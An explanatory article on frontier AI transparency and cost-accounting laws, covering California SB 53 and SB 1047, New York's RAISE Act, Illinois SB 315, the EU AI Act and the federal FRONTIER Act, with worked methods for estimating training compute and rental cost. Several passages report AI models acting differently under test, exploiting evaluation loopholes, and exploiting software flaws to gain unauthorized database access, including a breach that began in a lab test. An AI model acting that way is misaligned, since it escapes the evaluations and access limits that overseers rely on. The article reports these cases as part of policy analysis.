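# Transparency and cost-accounting requirements in frontier AI regulation

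## What frontier AI is and which laws ask for documentation

Transparency and cost-accounting requirements in frontier AI regulation oblige the companies that build the most advanced AI models to keep, publish or file records of how they test a model, what dangers they have found and what has gone wrong. Developers need cost accounting because most of these laws apply only above a certain size, which a developer measures by the computing power it has used or the money it has spent or earned. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2025, the European Union adopted its own in 2024, and the US Congress is debating a national version. A "documentation rule" is any requirement of this kind that lets the developer decide how to build the model.

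"Frontier AI" has no fixed technical meaning, but it usually refers to the most capable general-purpose models at the moment. A statute needs a criterion that companies can measure, and California's SB 53, the first US state law of this type, uses the amount of computation in training. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is one that learned from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to a wide range of tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, so a company can fall under the law before its model is finished.

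### How a large model is made

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The numbers start out random. During pre-training, the developer feeds the model text, and often code and images. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of fragments, the model can write, translate and program. Pre-training runs on tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

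Fine-tuning is further training on smaller and more carefully chosen material, which turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant. The developer may use example answers written by people, human ratings of the model's own answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. Fine-tuning usually costs far less than pre-training, although leading developers now use a lot of computing for reinforcement learning. Under SB 53, a model's computing total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so splitting the work into stages does not lower the total.

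During and after training, a developer's staff and sometimes outside specialists test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it tries to get around the developer's controls. Companies commonly publish some of the results in a document called a model card or system card.

Developers release models in two ways. Most leading US developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model, and the copies cannot be recalled. SB 53's definition of "deploy" covers both, since it includes making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. It does not include giving a model to an outside tester. Developers also use models internally before releasing them, and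 SB 53 gives the largest developers a separate reporting duty for this internal use.

These definitions measure computation in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The thresholds count total operations over the whole of training, however long it lasts. But the same abbreviation is also used for operations per second, a measure of chip speed, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, explains the legal thresholds that way. A modern data-centre chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. One such chip would need about 3,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, and 100,000 of them at full speed would need about twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

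### Documentation, licences, tests and liability

SB 53's transparency report is a typical documentation rule. Before or at the release of a new frontier model, the developer must publish a few basic facts about it, including its release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. An unflattering report still meets the requirement, and no official has to approve it before release. The developer can use an existing system card if it contains the required information. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act*, a March 2026 disclosure bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would offer companies a similar option.

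Under a licensing rule, by contrast, an activity is unlawful until an authority permits it. OpenAI publicly called for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, but none of the state laws requires a licence. Under a mandatory testing rule, a developer can release a model only if it goes through a safety evaluation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal that would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request for a federal evaluation programme. Developers that did not comply would be barred from deploying their models, including as open-source releases. A liability rule lets a company release a model but makes it pay for harm afterwards. Bill text from Sen. Blackburn's office has sections on developer liability for harm to businesses and consumers, along with a federal right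 to sue.

Statutes do not fit neatly into these types. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. Each developer chooses what goes into its framework, but the law goes a step beyond record-keeping because the state can seek a penalty if the developer breaks a written commitment.

The proposed federal law mixes the types further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. Although this resembles a licence, the statement covers identity, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the registration clause gives no official the power to judge the model. The bill would license the outside organisations that check the very largest developers.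 It would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to order the suspension of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

The public transparency reports under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not include how much compute or money went into a model, although those figures determine which developers have to report. A developer near the threshold must still keep accounts that are good enough to show whether it has to report.

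### From SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

The American laws began with a failed California bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have placed duties on model developers, companies that rent out computing power, and auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Industry fought it hard, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He also commissioned a study, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which appeared in June 2025 and emphasized transparency and testing by independent experts.

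SB 53, also written by Wiener, followed. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against whistleblowers on its safety staff. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue together with its affiliates, must also publish a framework, add summaries of its risk assessments to the transparency report, and regularly send the Office summaries of the risks from internal use. A smaller developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law, but only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

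New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which it later dropped. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, the legislature amended it in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. According to CSIS, the act resembles California's SB 53 in its main parts but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, where California generally allows 15 days. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, a date inferred from the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and the governor signed it in July. The Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring third-party evaluation, whereas California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used a third party.

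The European Union's rules came earlier than the American laws and are broader. The EU's AI Act requires documentation from providers of general-purpose models, including models well below the American threshold for frontier models. It also requires risk management for models that pose what the act calls systemic risk. A Code of Practice explains how companies can meet these duties. The EU thresholds are lower than the American ones, and regulators can designate a smaller model directly. The EU rules also cover harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, while the American laws cover only mass casualties or damage on the order of a billion dollars.

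Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill was aimed at a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill borrows much of its wording from SB 53 and sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large developers would also need a framework, registration and a yearly compliance audit, and very large ones would also have to retain a licensed verifier. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

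The federal text differs from the California law it is modeled on in two ways. First, it requires every frontier developer to include catastrophic-risk assessments in its transparency report. However, this means assessments under the developer's own framework, and only large developers must have one, so a smaller company may have little to report. Second, the federal penalty is broader than California's. It applies to any frontier developer, at up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

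| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Developers of very large models, compute providers, auditors | Safety and security protocol, risk assessment |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | All: transparency report, incident reports. Large: framework, risk summaries |
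| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect in January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Safety framework, incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; governor signed it in July 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Safety framework; third-party evaluation is compulsory |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Duties apply since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties where there is systemic risk | All: technical documentation, summary of training data. Systemic risk: safety framework, incident reports |
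| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending in the House; sponsor is redrafting it | Frontier developers in three tiers | All: transparency report, incident reports. Large: framework, registration, audit report. Very large: verifier's assessments |

### Congress in December 2026

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists no later step. The November elections have since changed who will handle the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. That gives Democrats a comfortable majority for passing bills in the House, but leaves them short of the 60 votes that most Senate legislation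 needs and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. Any frontier AI law will therefore still need Republican votes and probably President Trump's signature.

Trump has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 his administration set up a framework that lets companies give the government access to models before release, and in September he signed an accord with six technology executives that relies largely on voluntary internal and external auditing. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds bipartisan interest in several areas but calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain under divided government.

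Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat whose party elected him caucus chair in November, wants a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) before the new Congress meets on 3 January. He introduced the bill in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would have the Department of Homeland Security require covered companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Its documentation rule would require incidents to be reported within 15 days. Whether a company is covered would depend partly on what the computing for training would cost at US cloud prices.

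The bill may not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a reportable incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties. The July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model. The bill was still in committee in late November. It looks unlikely to pass by January, because lawmakers' other plans for the closing weeks centre on chip exports to China, which they can address through the annual defence bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, lapses and must be reintroduced.

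On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section outline of a new version she is preparing, which reverses the bill's most disputed clause. The July text would bar states from imposing new obligations on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, whereas the outline would let more protective state laws stand and displace only weaker ones. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would widen incident reporting and introduce disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the full text had not yet been released. Lieu is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

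As of 4 December there was no agreed text for a federal law, and lawmakers had not agreed on whether one should override state laws. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes several bills and discussion drafts in circulation. The leading ideas included mandatory incident reports, transparency rules and continuous independent evaluation, but there was no consensus on which would survive. The next fixed dates are in the states. New York's act takes effect in January, and California's Department of Technology has until 1 January to give its first recommendations on whether SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer still fit the technology.

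## What documentation rules are meant to achieve

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the study that followed the SB 1047 veto, describes transparency about AI models as an instrumental goal, necessary for accountability but often not sufficient for it. Documentation rules serve at least five purposes, and a document that works well for one can be useless for another.

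### Five purposes

One purpose of documentation rules is to give lawmakers evidence for later rules. Incident reports and large developers' summaries of the risks from internal use both provide such evidence. They succeed if a legislature can later cite the accumulated record as its reason for changing a definition or for adding or dropping a duty. Ten years without a reported incident would be an argument for repeal, provided regulators had grounds to think that none had occurred.

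Lawmakers also want to hold developers to promises they have already made. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release, describes SB 53 as writing into law the voluntary safety commitments of companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill does this through a document called the frontier AI framework. It would succeed if a developer followed its framework when doing so was against its interests, such as when it had to postpone a release, or if the state won a penalty from a developer that had not followed its framework. But companies can write vague promises, which are easier to keep than precise ones.

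Early warning also relies on incident reports, but here speed matters more than completeness, because an agency has to learn of a fault in one company's model in time for other companies to fix theirs. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a trick for getting around one model's safeguards often works on others. New York's 72-hour deadline suits this purpose better than California's 15 days. But a report written in three days will probably contain more errors, which makes it poorer evidence for lawmakers.

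The transparency report is for buyers and researchers. It works if a company picks a different model or adds its own safeguard because of something in the report, or if a researcher repeats a published test and gets a different result. Governments are buyers too, and Bommasani and colleagues list procurement among the ways the state benefits, along with better-designed policy and better-targeted enforcement.

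Finally, some records only establish which developers the rules cover, not whether a model is dangerous. These include logs of training compute, spending accounts and, under the FRONTIER Act, registration. They work if the regulator has a complete list of the developers above the threshold, and if a company near the threshold can show whether it is above or below it.

The purposes conflict most over secrecy. Buyers and researchers can use only what is public, while companies and their staff admit mistakes more readily in confidence. In American aviation, NASA runs a confidential system that collects safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator. As a compromise, the AI laws require some documents to be published and others to be sent to an agency.

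### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

The argument for starting with documentation comes from what AI researchers call the evidence dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, explains that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

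*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on how to implement SB 53, restates the dilemma and presents the law as a way to ease it. Lawmakers act now, but they mainly require companies to provide evidence. The next legislature can use that evidence if the danger turns out to be large, and if it turns out to be small, the state has imposed some paperwork.

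When the California Report used this reasoning in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks with unclear but growing evidence, alongside biological attacks and loss of control. By November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues could write that models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Lawmakers now have some of the evidence on hacking that they were waiting for, so the dilemma is a weaker reason to stop at documentation for that risk. The dilemma still applies to harms that nobody has yet observed, such as a biological attack that a model made possible.

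The California Report calls its answer to the dilemma "trust but verify." The state trusts developers to design and explain their own safety practices because they know the technology best. It then relies on others, including outside evaluators, whistleblowers and government agencies, to check those explanations. Most of the historical evidence for this approach comes from two industries that kept risk information to themselves.

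Tobacco is the better-known case. By the 1950s researchers had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies still paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and they lobbied for a single mild line of warning on cigarette packs rather than a stronger warning. Lawsuits brought internal documents to light. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general. The California Report puts the cost of the settlement at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

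The energy industry followed a similar course. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down climate risk, six months after a Stanford engineer warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment could have given policymakers the evidence earlier. They add that they are not suggesting AI companies share the motives of oil or tobacco companies.

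Both cases are a stronger argument for verification than for disclosure. Scientists had published the link between smoking and cancer by 1954, and the Surgeon General endorsed it in 1964. Academic climate projections agreed with ExxonMobil's internal ones. The public had access to the basic facts but had trouble telling them from the industry's version. A law that let tobacco companies describe their own risk assessments in their own words might only have given them another place to express doubt.

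The California Report's success stories also offer little support for disclosure rules, because in all three (pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts) the government told companies what to do. Federal regulators required seat belts in new cars from 1968, and the US road safety agency credits the belts with saving more than 8,900 lives a year. Bommasani and colleagues use these examples to show that an industry can thrive under regulation, but they offer little evidence about whether requiring companies to publish information would have achieved the same result.

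### The argument in five premises

Put formally, the case for a documentation rule runs as follows:

1. Governments lack information that they need in order to govern frontier AI.
2. Developers have that information.
3. Developers will not share enough of it unprompted.
4. A legal duty would bring it out.
5. Someone will be able to act on it.

Governments can already learn a lot about frontier AI without a new law, because officials can test any released model and companies can volunteer earlier access. But testing a model from outside does not reveal how a company protects its weights, what its staff noticed during training or what it does with models it has not released. For example, no customer could have examined the unreleased model behind the July breach of Hugging Face.

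It is less clear that developers have the missing information. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Bommasani and colleagues call current evaluation methods nascent and ad hoc, and they concede that developers alone cannot fully understand the technology's risks. Companies that host models for others may also know more than the developer about how people use them. It is fair to reply that developers still know more than anyone else about how they built and tested a model, and that a record of a poor test at least lets others see that it was poor. But this makes the case for documentation more modest, because a filing records what a company knows about a risk, and the actual risk may be larger or smaller.

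Companies already share a good deal of information. Twelve of them published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most had no legal duty to do so at the time. Supporters of regulation answer that voluntary disclosure is patchy, as a 2024 index of major developers found, and that a company can stop whenever it likes. A developer may also lose customers if it publishes an embarrassing test result while its rivals publish nothing. Wiener's press release accordingly promises a "level playing field," and Bommasani and colleagues expect public, verified disclosure to make companies compete on safety. This is plausible when the customers are large businesses, which may compare suppliers, but more speculative for everyone else.

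Companies may fail to disclose information even when the law requires it. The California Report cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, even though that field has a long tradition of reporting. Companies also have an incentive not to look hard for failures, because they would have to report the ones they find. American constitutional law also limits what companies can be required to disclose. Courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure mandate when the information is purely factual and uncontroversial, and an assessment of catastrophic risk is largely a matter of judgment.

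The usual remedy is to back the duty with penalties and other sources of information. SB 53 does some of this by banning false statements and protecting whistleblowers. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law still provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Bommasani and colleagues suggest combining mandatory reports with legal protection for those who file them, and they expect reporting to work best for risks that companies themselves want to reduce. That describes a leak of model weights, but not a test result that might delay a profitable release.

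The last premise, that someone will be able to act, is the weakest. Under SB 53, an alarming report does not by itself stop a release. Reviewing reports is also expensive. The California Report cites an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, but expects the benefits to be far larger. It also argues that agencies can often respond with powers they already have, and that the reports will show where they need new ones. For the most serious risks, this depends on a legislature moving quickly once it has the evidence, and the California Report's own account of climate policy gives reason to doubt that it would.

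### What research on disclosure laws has found

Other industries have had disclosure laws for decades, and researchers have studied their effects. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines 18 such policies, 15 in the United States and three international. It describes a cycle in which a company discloses information, users take it in and change what they do, and the company notices and changes its own behavior. The cycle can break at several points. A policy fails if nobody acts on the information, or if people act on it in ways that do not serve the policy's goal.

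Since 1997, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display an A, B or C from a health inspection in the front window. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005), a short research summary, reports that hygiene improved and hospitalizations for food-related illness dropped significantly. Diners already cared about clean kitchens, understood the grade at once, and saw it when choosing where to eat. *Full Disclosure*, from the same research program, generalizes these features into three conditions: the information must be valuable to its users, fit their routines and be comprehensible.

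Safety sheets for workplace chemicals meet none of the three well. In one study, workers understood only about 60 percent of the sheets' contents. Even a worker who understood everything could rarely change jobs or persuade a manager to buy a different chemical. The government wanted nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight, and those who only counted calories often kept eating the saturated fat that mattered most for disease.

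The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider are far more pessimistic in their 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*. They argue that mandated disclosure, which requires one party to a transaction to give the other information, may be the most common and least useful kind of regulation. Their examples are terms of service, medical consent forms and mortgage paperwork. They say hardly anyone reads these, fewer people understand them, and almost nobody makes better choices because of them. *Too Much Information*, a sympathetic review from the Cato Institute, stresses the book's further claim that piling up required information can do harm.

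Two replies in The Regulatory Review criticize the book on different grounds. One accuses Ben-Shahar and Schneider of overreach and of ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work. The other accepts that disclosure fails but calls it a "fig leaf" for a society that has not regulated its markets properly. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are closer to this second view than the criticism suggests, since their 2015 essay *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* urges policymakers to decide which problems need a real regulatory response and what kind would help. Fung and colleagues also treat disclosure as a complement to other regulation.

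### When the reader is a regulator

Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence concerns people who are busy, untrained and about to sign something. An agency official reads incident reports as part of the job, and can learn to compare those from different companies. The book's objections therefore apply most strongly to transparency reports meant to guide buyers, and much less to documents that go to the state.

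Documentation rules can also overwhelm officials with paperwork. The California Report warns that reporting systems in other fields have sometimes collected too much information to be useful, and it recommends starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident. SB 53 follows that advice by focusing on critical safety incidents, but this means it misses smaller failures that might have shown a pattern.

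Mortgage lending shows what regulators can do with disclosed data. A 1975 law that Congress strengthened in 1989 requires banks to disclose their lending by race, gender, income and neighborhood. A related law, the Community Reinvestment Act, lets regulators consider those figures when a bank seeks approval for a merger or acquisition. The data matter because they can affect a decision the bank cares about. SB 53 has no equivalent. The FRONTIER Act comes closer because it lets officials suspend a model in an emergency, but they would presumably use that power very rarely, whereas banks seek approval for mergers as a normal part of business.

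Fung and colleagues list six features of a problem that make disclosure likely to work. Two of them depend heavily on the reader, since communication has to be practical and users need the will and the capacity to act on what they learn. A well-staffed regulator improves the odds on both counts because it can handle a technical report that would baffle the public, but a small office with no AI specialists would not. Publishing part of the material partly compensates for a weak agency, because journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm, as Bommasani and colleagues observe.

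For disclosure to work, there must also be an information gap that it can close, and companies must be able to reduce the risk once it is known. Frontier AI partly meets both conditions. A company can tighten access to its model's weights or delay a release, but neither it nor the regulator can disclose an ability that no test has detected.

The remaining two features count against documentation rules whoever reads the reports. First, people must broadly agree on how to measure improvement, and there is no such agreement about catastrophic risk from AI. Second, it must be acceptable for some companies to improve while others do not. *Full Disclosure* illustrates this second feature with leaded gasoline. Congress could have required a label and let drivers choose, but lead damages children's nervous systems, and lawmakers banned leaded gasoline because they found it intolerable to leave some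 communities more exposed than others. Catastrophic AI risk resembles leaded gasoline more than restaurant hygiene, since one careless developer could harm people who never chose to use its model. By the standards of this research, documentation can help lawmakers prepare rules on catastrophic risk but is a poor substitute for them.

### How far "commonsense" fits

Calling documentation rules commonsense implies that they require little and that reasonable people should agree on them. Some people who otherwise favor light regulation support this claim. In a draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, Ball (2025) rejects prescriptive rules for such a young technology and proposes transparency requirements for the largest developers. Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years would have to publish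 a safety framework. The draft would also bar states for three years from imposing their own new disclosure mandates on how developers build and release models. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, evidently thinks a single federal rule is modest but a patchwork of state rules would be a burden.

Wiener makes a similar case from the other side of the debate, describing SB 53 as balanced and limited to a few well-resourced companies. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, see it as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. One argument for calling such rules minimal is that companies already produce much of the information for their own use. The California Report adds that so little is public today that companies could disclose more without giving up much security or commercial advantage. This is an informed judgment,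 and the report does not quantify the trade-off.

Others think the rules do too little to matter. ARI thinks SB 53 is unfit as a national standard and quotes Governor Newsom, who signed it, as saying that it "does a little, not enough." *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy think tank, reports the opposite complaint, that the law could be unduly burdensome and inhibit innovation. Both complaints can be true, because a report can take a lot of work to prepare and still give a regulator very little information.

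Opponents who fear that documentation is a first step toward heavier control are right about what its supporters want. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and write that it should not be the last word on governing advanced AI. Their views carry some weight because they are insiders, but they are not independent of the California Report. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write the Carnegie one, now works at Anthropic.

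A first step toward more regulation is easier to defend if later steps are based on what the reports reveal. But Illinois lawmakers voted to require third-party evaluation when California's SB 53 had been in force for less than five months. They may have been right, but they could have had little evidence from California's reports to rely on.

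## How to work out what a model cost to train

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that amount of computing cost more than $100 million. Under the final text, AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the developer would estimate the cost of renting that computing, using its reasonable assessment of average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before Congress, also values training at cloud prices.

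The price condition was added to the bill later. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early draft describes a test of 10^26 operations or similar performance, with no dollar figure. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objected that the later version required a model to meet both the computing and price conditions, so a large training run could escape the bill if computing was cheap enough.

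### Rent, cash and research spending

To apply the definition, a developer needs to know how many chip-hours it used (one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) and the market price of a chip-hour on the day training began. Fixing the date prevents later price changes from moving a model across the cost threshold during training. The total excludes salaries and the purchase of training data, but includes electricity and buildings because cloud companies recover those costs through the rent they charge for chips.

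A developer's cash spending can be very different from the market rent for its chips, especially if it owns them. Suppose a developer pays $30,000 for a chip. Spread evenly over six years, that is about 57 cents an hour before electricity and staff; over three years, it is $1.14. Companies disagree about which lifetime is realistic, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. A market-rent test avoids that dispute and treats owners and renters alike, but it can give an owner a cost several times higher than the one in its books.

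Research spending is broader still, since it includes experiments that never lead to a model. For example, the main results in *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on a new design for small language models, took about 3,700 chip-hours, but exploratory work that the researchers did not report took roughly 7,000 more. The whole project therefore used nearly three times the computing behind the published results. This was one small academic project, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio at a large company.

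A cloud provider's price schedule shows what one seller charges, often to customers who rent by the hour without a contract, whereas SB 1047 required a market average. The bill did not define that average, so a developer would have had to decide whether to include long-term contracts, foreign providers and older chips, and then defend its choice as reasonable.

### Whether anyone has to file the figure

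None of the enacted laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union appears to require developers to report a dollar figure for training. California's SB 53 identifies large developers by computing power and revenue, so it doesn't require one, according to the California Legislature's (2025) bill analysis. The EU comes closest to cost reporting, since it expects developers to estimate training compute in operations and document how they did so.

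Even SB 1047 would not have required developers to include training cost in their annual compliance statements to the state's attorney general. Those statements would have covered possible harms, the risk that the developer's safety protocol was insufficient, and how the signing officer had checked compliance. The state would still have needed to know the training cost in court, because penalties for the most serious violations would have been capped at 10 percent of the market value of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

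To show that a model fell below the cost threshold, a developer would have needed records of its chip-hours, the price it assumed and the date training began. A cloud provider may hold a second record. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of computing providers in regulation, says that a provider can estimate a customer's total computing use without knowing what the customer was doing. That total is an upper limit on the computing used in any single training run with that provider.

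### Two ways to count operations

A developer can calculate training compute from the model's design or from the use of its chips. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its July guidelines on general-purpose models. For a standard language model, the design-based formula is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model does about two to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. In the Commission's example, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

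For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations with 37 billion parameters and 6 × 10^25 with all 671 billion. EU law presumes that a model above 10^25 operations may pose systemic risk, so using the total would wrongly put DeepSeek-V3 at six times the threshold when it is at about a third of it.

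The hardware-based formula is:

Training compute = chips × hours × peak operations per hour × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At an assumed 50 percent utilisation, the run took about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

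The count depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If the true utilisation was 35 percent, the count would be 30 percent lower. The Commission allows an error of up to 30 percent of the reported estimate, so an error in this assumption alone could use up the entire margin. Developers measure utilisation during training, but outsiders working from published chip-hours usually have to guess it.

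The two methods are most useful together. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training on the H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market. If the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time. The estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations from the model's design implies a utilisation of about 35 percent, which is plausible. A result of 5 percent or 120 percent would have suggested that one of the reported numbers was wrong.

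Numerical precision complicates this check, because chips calculate faster when they use fewer digits. DeepSeek, for example, did much of its training with 8-bit numbers instead of the more usual 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, but a developer using the hardware method has to use the chip's peak speed at the precision it trained with, or the utilisation figure means little.

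### One training run at several prices

A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 40 percent utilisation. A run of exactly 10^26 operations on these chips needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. It costs $139 million at $2 per chip-hour and $69 million at $1. A run just over 10^26 operations would therefore meet SB 1047's $100 million condition at the higher price but not at the lower one, even though the model and its risks would be the same. The cost reaches $100 million at $1.44 per chip-hour.

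Rental prices in 2026 are well above that. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, a cloud company specialising in AI chips, raised its hourly price for an H100 without a long-term contract from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. At the new price, the example run costs about $313 million. *Какая амортизация GPU?* cites lower figures from the data company Silicon Data of just under $2 in January and close to $3 by August.

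| Price basis | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low price for illustration | $1.00 | $69 million | No |
| DeepSeek's assumption for the H800, 2024 | $2.00 | $139 million | Yes |
| Silicon Data, H100, August 2026 | About $3.00 | About $208 million | Yes |
| Nebius, H100 without a contract, October 2026 | $4.50 | $313 million | Yes |

Contract terms and location also affect the price. In October a provider in eastern China offered H100s on a five-year lease for about 14.58 yuan per chip-hour, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. That is roughly $2 at 7 yuan to the dollar, less than half the Nebius price. Large developers usually commit to computing capacity for years at a time, so hourly list prices probably overstate what they pay. SB 1047 left developers to decide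 whether its market average should reflect these discounts.

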